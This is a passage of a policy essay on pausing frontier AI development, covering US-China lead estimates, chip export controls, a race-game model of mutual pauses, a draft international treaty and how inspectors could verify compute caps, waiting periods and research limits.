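A law that binds only American companies would leave Chinese ones free to catch up. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Both figures are rough and come from people arguing for a policy, though Amodei and Scher's group draw different conclusions from them.

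In an older interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei suggested building a lead of perhaps two years and spending six months of it on safety. The same share of today's lead would be only six weeks to three months. The extra year or two that Amodei wants for alignment is at least as long as today's whole lead. Lifland expects safety work to take many years, so he concludes that the United States probably cannot make the risk very small without an agreement with China.

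Part of Amodei's answer is to lengthen the lead over China by restricting its access to chips. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools "the single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China close the gap. In an essay on AI leadership in 2028, Anthropic says it also wants to stop Chinese companies from training models on the output of American ones, and hopes that democracies can secure "a commanding lead by 2028". Mowshowitz reports that Amodei supports the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills on chip controls. Huang has opposed Amodei on China all year, according to Parekh's sequel, *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). Both men have a commercial interest, since export controls reduce Nvidia's sales and limit the chips available to Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

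An American slowdown might also slow China directly. Lifland and colleagues argue that Chinese companies would have weaker American models to copy and fewer new methods to steal. If half of China's progress came from copying, a nine-month lead could last up to 18 months during an American pause. Nobody has measured that share, and Chinese companies could still copy existing American models at first.

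In the race game, a longer lead makes it easier for the leader to slow down alone but harder to get both countries to slow down together. Suppose the leader would win 90% of the time if both countries made the same choice. The leader should then pause once C reaches about 1, even if its rival races, and it would still win about two-thirds of the time. But the country behind would join a pause only if C were at least 3.7, compared with 1.6 if the two were evenly matched, because racing gives it its only real chance of winning. Export controls could therefore discourage China from agreeing to a pause, unless the United States offered to relax them in return.

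China's incident hotline with the United States is not an answer to the calls for a slowdown. A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai notes that Anthropic's idea of a conditional pause would require leading laboratories in several countries to stop together under effective verification, so both the United States and China would have to take part. The centre also sees the idea as part of Anthropic's longer campaign to position itself in defence, cybersecurity and policy. It does not speak for the government, but its analysis suggests that Chinese readers may suspect an American company's motives even when they accept the logic of its proposal. The American think tank IFP recommends that the two governments use their existing dialogue on AI to draft guidelines on rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

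### Pausing first, then negotiating

The AI Futures Project favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if China seemed determined to race anyway, and they would go as slowly as they could without losing while the government tried to slow China down.

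This plan uses part of the American lead as a signal. In the race game, that makes sense if C is high enough for a mutual pause to last and the main obstacle is a lack of trust. If China's leaders think C is low, the signal would use up time without changing their choice. Negotiations could also outlast the lead. The first strategic arms talks between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years.

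One agreement the project would accept is the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted at MIRI. It would cap training runs and the number of chips outside monitored sites, and create a council led by the United States and China. Members would impose export controls on countries that stayed out and sanctions on those developing superintelligence, and could take stronger measures to disrupt that development. Existing models and narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. The restrictions might last for decades, until researchers had a record of solving alignment problems and broadly agreed that their methods would work on superintelligence.

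Scher and colleagues concede that the United States would give up its lead under their draft, that governments could abuse the new monitoring powers, and that the political will does not exist yet. They suggest starting with transparency measures and adding restrictions in stages.

Because the treaty would leave existing chips in use, a country that openly broke it could train a large model quickly. Colossus 2 could repeat a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten days at 40% of its 8-bit speed. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could increase the time needed to a decade or more, but everyone would also lose the benefits of today's AI. Scher and colleagues chose to leave the chips in use and rely on the other members to respond to a violation in time.

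### What inspectors can count

Each rule gives inspectors something to check, but a determined developer could still get around it.

| Rule | What inspectors can check | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on training runs | Where chips are, how much electricity they use, and whether they are training a model or running one | Better methods that need less computing |
| Waiting period | When a company registered a model and which models its researchers use | Lessons from testing the new model that help build the next one |
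| Limit on research computing | The share of computing power that goes to each use | Capabilities research under the name of safety |
| Safety conditions | Test results and incident reports | Dangers that nobody knows how to test for |
| Ban on some research | Publications, staff interviews and the methods in approved training runs | Ideas that researchers keep to themselves |

Chips are the easiest to count, but the count has to be nearly complete. If the world has the equivalent of 53 million H100s, inspectors who missed one in a thousand would miss 53,000. Running together at 40% utilisation, those chips could complete a prohibited training run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 13 hours, though they would need a year and a half to reach 10²⁷. The chips alone would use 37 megawatts, so anyone monitoring electricity would have a good chance of finding them if they were all in one place. Scher and colleagues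 also propose using intelligence agencies, surprise inspections and whistleblowers. Inspectors would need physical access to the chips at first, because there are no reliable devices yet for checking remotely how the chips are used.

A waiting period can be verified with less intrusive checks. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, annawang (2026) proposes that a company file a hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a model's parameters, with an auditor. The wait would start when the company filed the hash, and until it ended the company could use the model only for safety testing. Since any change to the parameters changes the hash, the company could not later pass off a newer model as the registered one. Auditors would still need access to internal records to check whether researchers had used the model early.

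Research is the hardest to monitor. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance frontier AI, few enough for governments to interview many of them and protect those who report violations. But a few people can make an important discovery without many chips. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the computing needed to reach a given ability by a factor of 7.2.
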